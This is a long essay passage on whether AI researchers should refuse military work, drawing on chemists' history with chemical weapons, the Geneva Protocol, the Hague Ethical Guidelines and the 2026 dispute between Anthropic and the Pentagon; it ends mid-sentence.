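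Defence officials talk more about rivals. The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Experts cited by Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, want the US military to prepare for fast and reckless enemy AI agents that operate with less oversight. That is a good reason to build defences against such agents, but a weaker reason to build similar ones. Not every refusal amounts to disarmament, because an engineer can decline to work on autonomous weapons and still strengthen her country's military by improving its logistics.

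People inside a company or ministry may also be able to change what it does. Sarah Yager, the human rights lead at OpenAI, at first doubted that her position was more than a publicity stunt. She now reports some early success in influencing the safety of the technology, but also says that what the military could do with AI keeps her up at night (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*). This is only one person's assessment of her own work, and she joined recently.

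### Taking part with red lines

Researchers and suppliers who take part can still set red lines, which are uses they rule out in advance whatever the expected benefit. Anthropic said it wanted to help defend the United States but would not allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Briefly's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* reproduces the two reasons that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave for refusing a "narrow set of cases". He said some uses could undermine democratic values, and others were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. A limit based on reliability should change as the technology improves, but one based on democratic values may have to stay.

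Some prominent critics of autonomous weapons have also helped write guidance for armies. Stuart Russell, who signed the 2018 pledge, was a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry set up. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) accepts that armed forces will use AI, asks them to build legal and ethical safeguards into it from the start, and proposes red lines on AI's role in nuclear decisions.

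Even Galliott would let manufacturers refuse certain projects. But he also thinks a designer may do wrong by deciding alone not to do something that society has approved and requires of him. This would leave an individual engineer little room to refuse work when her limits are stricter than her government's.

Red lines in a contract also need the customer's agreement. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", rejected the company's limits and designated it a supply chain risk. A supplier that wants to influence military AI from inside may therefore have to choose between keeping its limits and remaining a supplier.

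### The replacement argument

Many people who favour taking part also think refusal is futile. They expect replacement, meaning that another person, firm or country will do the refused work. The earlier game with ten specialists makes this argument exact. The project needs eight people, so three refusals stop it. If five equally capable outsiders are willing to step in, the project can draw on 15 people, and stopping it takes refusals from eight of the original ten.

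If *n* specialists can do the work, *m* outsiders will replace those who refuse, and the project needs *k* people, stopping it takes *n* + *m* − *k* + 1 refusals.

| Willing outsiders | Refusals needed to stop the project | Share of the original ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 8 | 80% |
| 7 | 10 | 100% |
| 8 or more | Impossible | – |

In the 2019 survey, 31% of AI researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons. Even if they all kept their word, they would be far too few to stop a project with five outsiders.

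Outsiders also make an agreement more fragile. As before, a specialist needs at least a 40% chance that her refusal will stop the project. Suppose she considers joining a pact with just enough members to stop it, so that every other member has to keep the promise. If members decide independently, each of the other two in a pact of three has to be about 63% likely to keep it, because 0.63² is about 0.4. In a pact of eight, each of the other seven has to be about 88% likely to do so.

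There is probably no shortage of outsiders, at least among companies. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* indicates that the commercial AI industry sees the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its difficult contracting rules.

The arithmetic correctly shows whether refusals would stop the project, but they can also damage a project that continues. If seven of the ten specialists refuse, the project can continue only by recruiting all five outsiders, who may need months of training, charge more or do worse work. If the work carries a stigma, some of them may refuse or demand higher pay. A weapon finished two years late may be ready only after the war it was meant for has ended or a treaty has banned it.

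The Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026 gives some idea of these difficulties. In March, Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said that recertifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months and that the change would reduce productivity, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* points out that installing another model takes minutes, but retraining people who rely on the old one takes much longer.

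The switch took about seven months. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers. The department finished by early October, though it had planned to finish by the end of August, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean news report based on the BBC's.

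It is harder to tell whether quality suffered. Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, faster than both, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the replacement models themselves.

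The firms that might take Anthropic's place did not seem to suffer from any stigma either. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that small defence AI companies suddenly received calls from generals and wealthy investors. Michael also concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. It now uses several suppliers, which will give the next company that refuses less leverage than Anthropic had.

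This is weaker support for the replacement argument than it looks, because much of what the other suppliers took over was work that Anthropic had been willing to do. The Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence data through the Maven system, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The switch doesn't show whether anyone else has supplied the autonomous weapons or mass surveillance that Anthropic ruled out.

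### Does "someone else will do it" excuse the person who does it?

*The moral problem of worse actors* (Wisor, 2014) discusses a case in which refusing to work on weapons would not stop the work. George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, has a family to support, and a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He objects to the weapons, but if he declines, someone without his scruples will take the job and pursue the work with great zeal.

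Wisor thinks it can be permissible, and sometimes obligatory, to do something normally wrong if a replacement would do much more harm. He rejects the view that George should ignore the consequences of refusing, since these might include hundreds of millions of deaths. He also rejects the view that only consequences matter, since it would require a commander to lead a massacre of a thousand villagers if his deputy would otherwise kill the same thousand and break one other person's finger.

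Wisor's argument gives people much less of an excuse than "someone else will do it" suggests, because it applies only when the replacement would do worse. If an equally careful engineer would take the job, the consequences are the same either way, and the original reasons against the work still stand. The excuse also weakens as people become less sure who would replace them or how much worse that person would be. Wisor thinks nobody can have a duty to take part in the most terrible acts, whoever the replacement is.

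Even when the excuse holds, Wisor considers the work objectionable and thinks George should say so publicly, keep the harm as low as he can, help to compensate victims and support rules that would spare others the same choice. George can't do this with integrity while collecting promotions and growing bonuses for productivity. An engineer who joined a targeting team for his reasons would therefore have to support a treaty that could shut down her own project. Bordes believes that defence work is right, so he doesn't need this excuse, which is meant for people who do work they think is wrong.

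### Where the views part

People can support a treaty, work on air defence and refuse to build autonomous weapons, all at the same time. Much of the remaining disagreement is about four questions of fact:

- **Did chemists' norms restrain states?** If governments gave up chemical weapons for their own military and political reasons, the comparison with chemistry supports treaties much more than codes.
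- **Can inspectors verify limits on AI weapons?** If they can't, a treaty may restrain only the states that were willing to comply anyway, and officials have a stronger case for preparing against reckless rivals.
- **Do codes change what people do?** A shared refusal depends on people keeping a promise when it costs them money or a career.
- **Does refused work get done anyway?** The answer has to include how soon, at what price and how well, because a refusal that only delays a weapon may still be worth making.

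## What chemists did about chemical weapons before the 1993 ban

Chemists' broad support for the treaty against chemical weapons, which the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons cites, came late. Leading chemists built the gas weapons of the First World War. From 1925 to 1970, the American Chemical Society, the main body of chemists in the United States, officially opposed the treaty against using such weapons.

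### Chemists in the First World War

Fritz Haber, who directed a chemistry institute in Berlin, proposed chlorine to the German army after its tear gas shells had achieved little. *Ethics of Chemical Weapons Research* (Schummer, 2018) reports that he supervised the release of about 168 tons of the gas near Ypres, Belgium, on 22 April 1915, which killed hundreds of soldiers. Many senior German officers detested the weapon at first and had more scruples about it than Haber did. Haber's institute grew from fewer than 20 employees in 1914 to nearly 2,000 in 1918. About 150 of them were scientists, including the future Nobel laureates Otto Hahn, James Franck and Gustav Hertz.

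The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 had already banned poison in war, as well as projectiles for spreading asphyxiating gases. Haber later argued that gas from a cylinder was not a projectile, and that legality was in any case the responsibility of the army's chief, Erich von Falkenhayn. He also believed that a scientist serves humanity in peacetime and his country in war. Schummer replies that a duty to one's own nation isn't a moral duty, because morality has to be impartial. This argument is too simple, since most people think they owe more to their families and fellow citizens than to strangers. But duties to one's country have limits, and Germany had itself ratified the Hague rules.

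Haber's career also tests whether experts can restrain an army from inside. He could supply mustard gas but had no say over when the army used it. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff that using it made sense only if Germany could win within a year, before its enemies copied the weapon. The army began using it that July, the war went on, and France was making its own a year later.

American chemists were just as willing. Within two months of the US declaration of war in April 1917, the Bureau of Mines had recruited 118 chemists from 21 university laboratories, three companies and three federal agencies. Engineers and chemists held most of the senior posts in the agency that first ran the gas programme, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Few of them had a background in weapons. Lee Lewis, after whom the blister agent lewisite is named, was better known for his work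 on public swimming pool water. By the armistice, the army's Edgewood Arsenal was producing 30 tons of mustard gas a day.

By Schummer's count, the warring countries together made about 150,000 tons of poison. Estimates of deaths from it range from about 90,000 to 300,000, partly because doctors often couldn't tell whether gas or shrapnel had killed a man.

The profession did not shun the chemists who had worked on gas weapons. Haber won the Nobel Prize for his earlier work on ammonia. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry chose Charles Moureu, who had run France's offensive gas research, as its first president. William Pope, whom Britain had knighted for his work on gas, succeeded him in 1922. *Haber at 150* (2019) describes the outrage over Ypres as immediate but short-lived, because the Allies were using gas themselves within months. Supporters of a code for AI researchers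 hope that stigma will deter people from weapons work, but there was very little such stigma among chemists in the 1920s.

### The objectors

The best-known critic was Hermann Staudinger, a German chemist who taught in neutral Zurich and later won a Nobel Prize. TU Freiberg's *A Woman Says No* quotes a memorandum in which he wrote that chemists would in future have a duty to draw attention to the dangers of modern technology. Haber accused him of stabbing Germany in the back.

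Staudinger's reasons were mainly technical. He set them out in *La technique moderne et la guerre*, which the Red Cross's journal, the *Revue internationale de la Croix-Rouge*, published on 15 May 1919. Poisons had once been rare, he argued, but industry could now produce phosgene as easily as explosives, and could make millions of tons of it. Even the weakest country could make such weapons, and no country could use them to protect itself. Staudinger concluded that military defence in the traditional sense had become an illusion, and asked the Red Cross to repeat its 1918 warning about poison gas.

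A few years later, in *Rapport technique sur la guerre chimique*, a report for the Red Cross, Staudinger no longer wanted a special ban on gas. He judged it no more inhuman than older methods of fighting, and he saw no reason to single it out because explosives would be about as dangerous in a future war. He would still have welcomed an agreement against using gas behind the front, where it threatened women and children, if the agreement also covered every other kind of attack. He added that he had never meant to pass moral judgement on gas warfare. The translator of his 1919 article had rendered the German *unheilvoll*, roughly "disastrous", as the French for "criminal".

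So the profession's most famous objector was objecting to modern war in general, though other scientists, such as the Swiss biochemist Gertrud Woker, campaigned specifically against gas. Haber's wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, killed herself shortly after Ypres. Popular accounts, including TU Freiberg's, count her among the objectors, but there is little evidence that she was an outspoken pacifist or that she died in protest at his work.

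Diplomats also hoped scientists would help limit gas warfare. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that Britain asked the League of Nations in 1920 to consider the use of gas, partly to mobilise scientists against the development of new agents. The League's military advisers answered that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The following year Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, suggested an appeal to scientists to publish all their research on war gases. He reasoned that no country would gain much by using gas if every country knew what the others knew. The professional norm of openness he proposed would have required scientists to reveal what their own governments wanted to keep secret.

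### The American Chemical Society against the Geneva Protocol

In 1922 the US Senate approved a treaty against gas warfare by 72 votes to none, seven weeks after the signing. The treaty never took effect because France refused to ratify it over its rules on submarines. The American delegation helped revive the ban at a conference in Geneva, where governments signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925. The protocol forbids using poisonous gases and bacteriological methods in war, but it does not stop states from making or storing them, and it has no inspections or penalties.

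The American Chemical Society opposed the ban within seven weeks. At a meeting in Los Angeles, over a thousand members declared it a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925). They argued that giving up gas meant a return to "the old butchery" and that ratification would hinder military research, and they accused pacifists of undermining national defence.

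This meeting must have taken place in August 1925, although some later accounts put it in August 1926. The Auckland Star printed its report on 6 August 1925. The society's letters from the 1970s date the resolution to 3 August 1925, and Belmont's *History Project*, a history of the society's Southern California section, also places the national meeting in Los Angeles that year. The letters attribute the resolution to the society's Council and the newspaper attributes it to the members, so both may have voted. The society therefore took its position before President Calvin Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate, and opponents had 16 months to campaign before the debate.

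The American Chemical Society had close ties to the army's Chemical Warfare Service. At least 500 of the society's members had served in it during World War I, and peace threatened the service's budget. A photograph from April 1925 shows members visiting Aberdeen Proving Ground, an army test site, to see new work on chemicals and explosives (American Chemical Society, 1925). Some of these chemists no doubt wanted to protect jobs and research money. But many people with no such interest made the same two main arguments, that the country had to be prepared and that gas was humane.

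The case for gas as a humane weapon relied on casualty figures. Opponents of the Protocol often pointed out that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with only 3% of gas casualties, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane defended gas on similar grounds in a 1926 book.

The figures have several weaknesses. They cover armies with gas masks, which civilians in a bombed city would not have had. Schummer notes that records are poor for the eastern fronts, where soldiers rarely had protection, and that mustard gas can cause fatal cancer years later. The comparison also holds only if gas replaces shells. If an army wounds 1,000 soldiers with gas instead of shells, about 30 die instead of 250. If it fires as many shells as before and wounds another 1,000 with gas, about 30 more die. In the First World War, armies mostly used gas in addition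 to explosives, sometimes to drive men out of cover so that the explosives would be more effective.

In early 1926 Edgar Fahs Smith, a chemist who had chaired the subcommittee on gas at the 1922 Washington conference, visited President Coolidge and spoke against the Geneva Protocol. The American Chemical Society lobbied every senator, arguing that "any effective weapon available will be used". Frank Kellogg, the secretary of state, met the society's representatives in November but could not get them to compromise.

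The Senate debate opened on 9 December 1926. William Borah, who managed the Protocol on the floor, quoted General John Pershing, the American commander in the war, who considered gas a cruel and improper use of science. Senator David Reed replied that in a war with a Central American country it would be more merciful to disable the enemy temporarily with gas than to blow them up. Joseph Ransdell, who championed the society and the chemical industry, hoped that senators would make sure the Protocol never came before them again. The administration saw no chance of a two-thirds majority and withdrew it without a vote.

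It is hard to say how much of this was the chemists' doing. EBSCO also lists the American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons among the opponents, and NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, emphasises lobbying by the army's chemical branch. Coolidge's own side also erred by letting the Protocol wait for almost 18 months, failing to organise its support from the army and navy, and doing little to rally the public. The chemists' particular contribution was technical authority. Most senators knew little about gas, and the country's experts were telling them that it was both useful and merciful.

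Members who disagreed with the society had little to appeal to. Its official position made support for weapons research the respectable view among American chemists, which strengthened the case for chemical weapons. A body of AI researchers could do the same for military AI if most of its members thought the technology protected their country.

### The reversal of 1970

The society kept its official position for 45 years. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and promised to resubmit the Protocol to the Senate, which he did in August 1970. The society's Board reversed the position on 13 September, and its Council followed two days later. Alan Nixon (1973), then the society's president, quotes their resolution in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The resolution supports "the recent action of the President of the United States" and replaces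 the one from August 1925.

The profession followed the government on the central question of ratification. The society announced its new view only after the president had made it safe to do so. Its members may have changed their minds before 1970, however, since the society later described the reversal as the result of several years of study.

The president had interpreted the Protocol as allowing tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had used in Vietnam. In June 1973 the society's Board voted, with one dissent, to support ratification without that exception, and the Council agreed in August. Many members had something to lose from a broad ban, since about 70% of them worked in industry. The society was joining a campaign that others had started. In April 1971 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had asked the president to reconsider his interpretation, and Senator Hubert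 Humphrey had introduced the resolution that the society endorsed.

The society then lobbied for the Protocol, which it had once lobbied against. Charles Price (1974), a former president of the society, wrote to Senator Jacob Javits that he had given its views to a House subcommittee that year. The House later voted overwhelmingly for ratification. Price enclosed the society's letter asking President Gerald Ford for a meeting. Ford ratified the Protocol on 22 January 1975. The chemists got only part of what they wanted, because the United States still held that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. However, Ford gave up most first use of both in war as a matter of policy.

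Chemical companies lobbied against the Protocol in the 1960s, but later refused to make a new generation of chemical weapons for the US government and helped negotiators with the CWC. They probably changed course mainly because Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, and other scandals had damaged their reputations. Stigma seems to have influenced these companies, which could lose customers, more than it had influenced Haber's colleagues.

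### Matthew Meselson and the value of access

Some scientists acted well before their profession did. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, had advised the US government's arms control agency in 1963. In 1967 he helped organise a petition in which about 5,000 scientists asked President Lyndon Johnson to review policy on chemical and biological weapons and to stop using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Johnson did not do so. Two years later Meselson sent papers to Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard and who was by then President Nixon's national security adviser. The papers argued for ratifying the Geneva Protocol and giving up biological weapons, and Nixon decided to do both.

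Meselson deserves only part of the credit. Nixon also acted because his officials doubted the military value of biological weapons and Congress was increasingly critical of chemical warfare in Vietnam. Still, Meselson gave the administration detailed arguments while it was deciding what to do. The petition had many more signatories, but it reached a president who was fighting the war it criticised.

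In January 1974 Meselson congratulated the American Chemical Society on its new position but suggested that it write directly to the president and the secretary of state. He said such letters "enter the official machinery" and could achieve more than newspaper coverage. Bernard Friedman (1974), the society's president that year, liked the idea and promised to send both men a statement that his staff were already preparing. He wrote to President Ford in September. When Price wrote to Javits in November, he sent Meselson a blind copy.

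None of this depended on a code of ethics or on anyone refusing to work. Meselson's influence came from expertise, persistence and the luck of having a former colleague in the White House. That supports the case for researchers working on treaties, but a profession can't count on one of its members having such a connection.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The strongest evidence that some norm restrained the use of chemical weapons comes from the Second World War, when the main powers in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle. The usual explanations are fear of retaliation, military doubts about gas, the law, and revulsion. Comparing who used gas, and against whom, helps separate these explanations.

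| Attacker and opponent | Could the opponent reply with gas? | Had the attacker ratified the Protocol? | Did the attacker use gas in battle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, from 1935 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Germany against the Allies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain against Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan | Yes, though not against American cities | No | No |

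Fear of retaliation fits this pattern best. Italy and Japan used gas on people who could not retaliate with it, while Germany and Britain, which could have gassed each other's cities, did not use it. At the start of the war, the Allies promised to follow the Protocol but reserved the right to retaliate, according to the encyclopedia article *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. From 1942, Britain and the United States openly threatened massive retaliation if their enemies used gas first.

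Soldiers also had practical reasons to avoid gas. At Ypres the Germans had called off seven attempts because of the wind, and at Loos in September 1915 British gas injured many British troops. Masks had made gas much less deadly, and poisoned ground hinders an army that wants to advance quickly. These doubts applied mainly to well-equipped opponents, so they did not protect Ethiopians.

Law alone explains less, since Italy used gas after ratifying the Protocol and the United States refrained without having ratified it. But the Protocol probably made deterrence work better. Zanders describes it as a contract between its parties, which no longer bound a state once an enemy had broken it. It therefore allowed retaliation, and because it prohibited any use of gas at all, each side knew what would provoke the other. The law also affected preparations. American presidents kept to the Protocol even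 without ratification, and the US military bought no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937.

Revulsion can hardly explain Germany's restraint, because the Nazis murdered millions of Jews and other civilians with gas. It may have mattered more in democracies. American restraint against Japan is the hardest to explain by fear of retaliation alone, since by 1945 Japan had little ability to strike back. President Franklin Roosevelt disliked gas and had publicly promised not to use it first. In Britain, however, Winston Churchill asked his planners in July 1944 to study gas attacks on Germany, and he dropped the idea after they advised against it on military grounds.

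Chemists' professional norms therefore explain very little of the wartime restraint. Governments had all the gas they wanted, and chemists kept improving it. In the late 1930s chemists at the German company IG Farben discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin, reportedly while looking for insecticides, and Germany had large stocks of both during the war. In 1944 the Nobel laureate Richard Kuhn discovered soman, which was deadlier still. Some chemists may have refused such work without leaving any record, but too few did to interrupt the supply.

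Scientists may have had a small indirect influence through the law. Zanders credits public opinion with helping to bring gas onto the League's agenda, and warnings from people like Staudinger and Woker contributed to public fear. In 1924 the League also circulated a report on future chemical and bacteriological warfare that drew on leading chemists and bacteriologists. To the extent that the Protocol strengthened deterrence, these scientists deserve some of the credit for warning and advising governments. At the time, the largest organised effort by American chemists was against the Protocol.

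## The Hague Ethical Guidelines

Chemists agreed on an international ethical text about chemical weapons only after governments had banned the weapons. A group of experts finished the Hague Ethical Guidelines in September 2015, 18 years after the CWC came into force. They wrote the guidelines to support an existing law, so the text is not evidence that a professional code can bring about a ban, though it might show how a code can help maintain one.

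### From a German proposal to a shared text

In November 2014, Germany proposed ethical guidelines for chemists at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The treaty's member states welcomed the plan a month later. Scientists wrote the text, and the OPCW hosted both of the workshops where they worked on it. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015), its director-general called the project "an initiative by scientists for scientists", although the proposal had come from a government.

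Eighteen people from universities, industry and chemical societies attended the first workshop in March 2015. Amir Imani, who then worked for the OPCW, had compared the wording of 63 codes relevant to chemistry. Only seven mentioned the misuse of chemicals and only three mentioned weapons, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Workshop on Guidelines for the practice of Chemistry* (2015). The sample was incomplete and left out the German Chemical Society's 1995 code, which did name chemical weapons. Still, most of the codes in the sample ignored the subject at a time when governments had already destroyed most of their declared chemical weapons.

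A committee of five drafted the guidelines, and 33 people met in September to finish them. Most were academics or represented chemical societies and companies. A few worked for defence institutions, including Britain's laboratory at Porton Down, an Australian defence research agency and China's defence ministry. They could endorse the guidelines because the CWC bans only chemical weapons and allows research on protection against them.

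The language became softer between the two meetings. In March participants wanted chemists to use their achievements "exclusively" for the benefit of humankind and the environment, and thought the key elements should be "universally binding". By September "exclusively" had disappeared from the main principle, and the elements "should be applied universally". The OPCW report does not explain the changes. The group had no power to bind anyone, and may have chosen wording that was more honest about that.

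The drafters wanted to prevent chemical weapons from re-emerging. The destruction of declared stocks was nearly complete in 2015 and ended in 2023, but chemists still know how to make the weapons, and inspectors cannot watch every laboratory. The director-general also warned the drafters about non-state attackers and about how easily people can obtain toxic industrial chemicals. Attackers in Syria have used chlorine, an ordinary chemical for purifying water.

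### The nine elements

The preamble to the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* addresses "chemistry practitioners", a term that covers anyone trained in chemistry and anyone else who handles chemicals, including warehouse workers. Under the core element, practitioners should use chemistry to benefit humankind and protect the environment. They should also promote sustainable development, respect fundamental rights, maintain a strong culture of safety and security, and exchange information about peaceful uses. Under the element on education, schools, companies and others should equip everyone in the field to take responsibility for their work.

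Only the element on awareness and engagement mentions chemical weapons. Under it, teachers, practitioners and policymakers should know that chemicals can be used as weapons or as ingredients for them, and should work to prevent misuse. None of the nine elements explicitly tells chemists to refuse to make chemical weapons. Frank, Forman and Cole-Hamilton (2017), in *Chemical Weapons*, imagined a day when chemists would vow not to take part in developing new weapons of war, and admitted that this might sound naive. Such a vow would go much further than the guidelines, which Frank had endorsed two years earlier.

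Accountability is the most demanding element. Practitioners have to protect chemicals, equipment and facilities against theft and diversion, and ensure that nobody uses them for "illegal, harmful or destructive purposes". They should know the laws that apply to their work and report any misuse of materials or scientific knowledge to "the relevant authorities". A chemist who learned that a former student was designing a nerve agent would therefore have to report it, even if nothing was missing from her own laboratory.

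Nobody could fully meet the duty to *ensure* peaceful use. A company that sells chlorine to a waterworks can check its customer, but it can't control what happens if the chlorine is later stolen. The OPCW has been working on practical guidance for such checks. In February 2025, experts met in Nairobi to revise a draft of its "Know Your Customer" guidelines, according to the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025).

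The guidelines include a duty to report but offer no protection to the person who reports. In a secret state programme, the relevant authority may also belong to the government that runs it. The duty is therefore much better suited to reporting a thief, a terrorist or a rogue employee than a scientist who, like Fritz Haber, works for his own country's army.

The oversight element gives supervisors an additional responsibility to ensure that the people under them do not use chemicals, equipment or facilities for the same forbidden purposes. This makes sense because weapons programmes divide up the work. A junior chemist in Haber's institute might have known about only one step in the process, while Haber knew the purpose of the whole programme. But the duty applies only to supervisors, and the guidelines give a junior chemist no right to refuse a supervisor's order.

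### Material for other codes

The guidelines do not directly bind anyone and carry no penalty. The drafters offered them as material for others to use in their own codes, and a later OPCW leaflet, *The Hague Ethical Guidelines*, says they are not a "one-size-fits-all rulebook". A footnote in the original explains that "codes" can range from an aspirational oath to enforceable terms of employment. An employer could therefore dismiss a chemist for failing to report misuse only if it had already written that duty into its own rules.

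The drafters also decided that a code "need not mention chemical weapons or the CWC" to support the treaty's goals. They allowed this because participants in the September workshop thought the people who intend to use a code must ultimately write it themselves, and because a society of food chemists may care more about a general rule against harmful uses than about one on nerve gas.

A drawback of the guidelines is that a chemical society can endorse them without changing its own code. Before the guidelines, 60 of the 63 codes in Imani's sample did not mention weapons, and all 60 could continue to omit them. Members who had never heard of the CWC would not learn about it from such a code.

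### Ten years of uptake

The best-known product of the guidelines is the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. Thirty scientists from 18 countries drafted it in 2016 at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur. The American Chemical Society, which had once lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, organised the workshop, and the US State Department paid for it. According to the OPCW (2016), Kabrena Rodda, one of the organisers, described the code as the first international one to use the guidelines' key elements.

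The OPCW's announcement also credits the guidelines with inspiring the code's creation, which overstates their influence. Nancy Jackson and Steven Hill of the American Chemical Society presented the project at the first workshop in March 2015, six months before the guidelines existed, and were already planning a drafting meeting in Bangladesh. The guidelines probably shaped the code's contents, but chemists would have written a code of this kind anyway. The two groups also overlapped, as Rodda, Jackson and Hill all endorsed the guidelines.

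The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) endorsed the guidelines in 2016. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), which represents the industry, compared them with its own safety programme, Responsible Care. According to ICCA, it then sent the guidelines to all its members and recommended that they take note of them, share them and refer to them on their websites. It did not ask members to change how they make or sell chemicals.

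Some members of the OPCW's advisory board on education went further and persuaded chemical societies and industry councils to condemn the use of chlorine as a weapon, according to The Trench's *Promoting chemical knowledge*. This comes closer to creating a stigma, though it may not deter a commander who has decided to use chlorine.

For the guidelines' tenth anniversary in August 2025, young chemists from Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands visited the OPCW and discussed the future of the guidelines with two people who had helped write them (Schneider and Schlemper-Scheidt, 2025). The OPCW's advisory board was already considering a revision. In February 2025 it named compliance and the misuse of technology as possible gaps, according to the *Report of the Eighteenth Session of the Advisory Board* (OPCW, 2025).

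By June the board supported an update, and its chair had suggested an explicit reference to AI in chemical research. Members also wanted a better explanation of why non-binding agreements matter and "a stronger argument explaining why ethics matter", according to the OPCW's *Report of the Nineteenth Session of the Advisory Board* (2025). The guidelines had by then been promoted for ten years.

### Did chemists behave differently?

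Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether the guidelines changed what chemists do, or a survey of how many chemists have heard of them. Endorsements, workshops and translations show that organisations spread the text, but a chemist can attend a workshop without changing how they work.

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the OPCW ran 35 training courses, seminars and workshops for 882 participants. To evaluate its training, it also surveyed people who had attended its chemical safety and security programme from 2022 to 2024. The OPCW reported that 90% of respondents thought their understanding had improved significantly or very significantly, and 96% had shared what they learned with colleagues. These results are participants' opinions of a broader programme, and they don't show whether anyone refused a suspicious order or reported a theft.

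Repeating Imani's count would be a modest but useful test, showing whether more than seven codes in 63 now mention misuse. If the number had barely changed, the guidelines would have failed at their most immediate task. If it had risen, researchers could then study whether chemists with a code that mentions misuse report more of what they see. Comparing reports would be difficult, because a rise could mean either more misuse or more vigilance.

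Chemists' awareness of the treaty is just as poorly documented. Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Convention, a Treaty for the Future?* asserts that even many chemists with degrees lack relevant knowledge and that most countries' university courses never mention chemical weapons, but it cites no survey. The OPCW's advisory board had the impression that young people in the chemical industry often think the subject is irrelevant to their work.

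There is better evidence about life scientists, whose field has been covered by the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* reports that studies in countries including Britain, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine found that practising life scientists knew little about the convention or about how others might misuse their research. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that awareness in Switzerland varied by field. Researchers who worked with dangerous pathogens discussed misuse regularly, while participants in other fields thought that few of their colleagues were aware of it.

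In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at a prestigious American university in early 2022. They randomly divided the participants into groups and asked each group about a different risk, such as laboratory accidents or deliberate misuse. Of those asked about misuse, 82% at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it, but only 13% had received training on it. Of 24 postdocs, students and other non-faculty researchers, only one considered misuse as often as they thought a typical scientist in their field should.

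The groups were small, most participants worked with fairly harmless organisms, and Greene and colleagues asked about risks rather than the treaty. But what participants did differed greatly from what they believed. A code that persuades scientists they are responsible may therefore achieve little, because most of these scientists already thought so.

Chemists may know the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) better than biologists know the Biological Weapons Convention. Unlike the biological treaty, the CWC requires many companies to declare what they make and admit inspectors. A plant manager who has shown inspectors around will remember the CWC, but a university chemist who has never met an inspector may know as little about it as biologists know about their treaty.

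### From drug discovery to military AI

One group of AI researchers has borrowed from the guidelines. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes software that a small American company used to find medicines and avoid toxic side effects. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series where scientists meet experts in arms control and security (also described in Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*). To prepare, the company's researchers tested whether the software could propose highly toxic molecules instead. It could, but the researchers never made any of the molecules.

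Urbina and colleagues admitted that they had not considered the possibility of misuse before the invitation. This fits surveys of biologists and supports prompting researchers to think about misuse. They suggested that companies in the field agree on a code of conduct, inspired by the Hague guidelines, to train employees, secure their technology and prevent misuse. They also wanted a hotline to the authorities and more ethics training for computing students.

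These companies can borrow the chemists' language almost unchanged because the CWC already covers the harm they fear. Developing a chemical weapon is illegal whether a person or a program thought of the molecule. For military AI in general, there is no comparable treaty. The difference shows in an accountability element rewritten for AI researchers:

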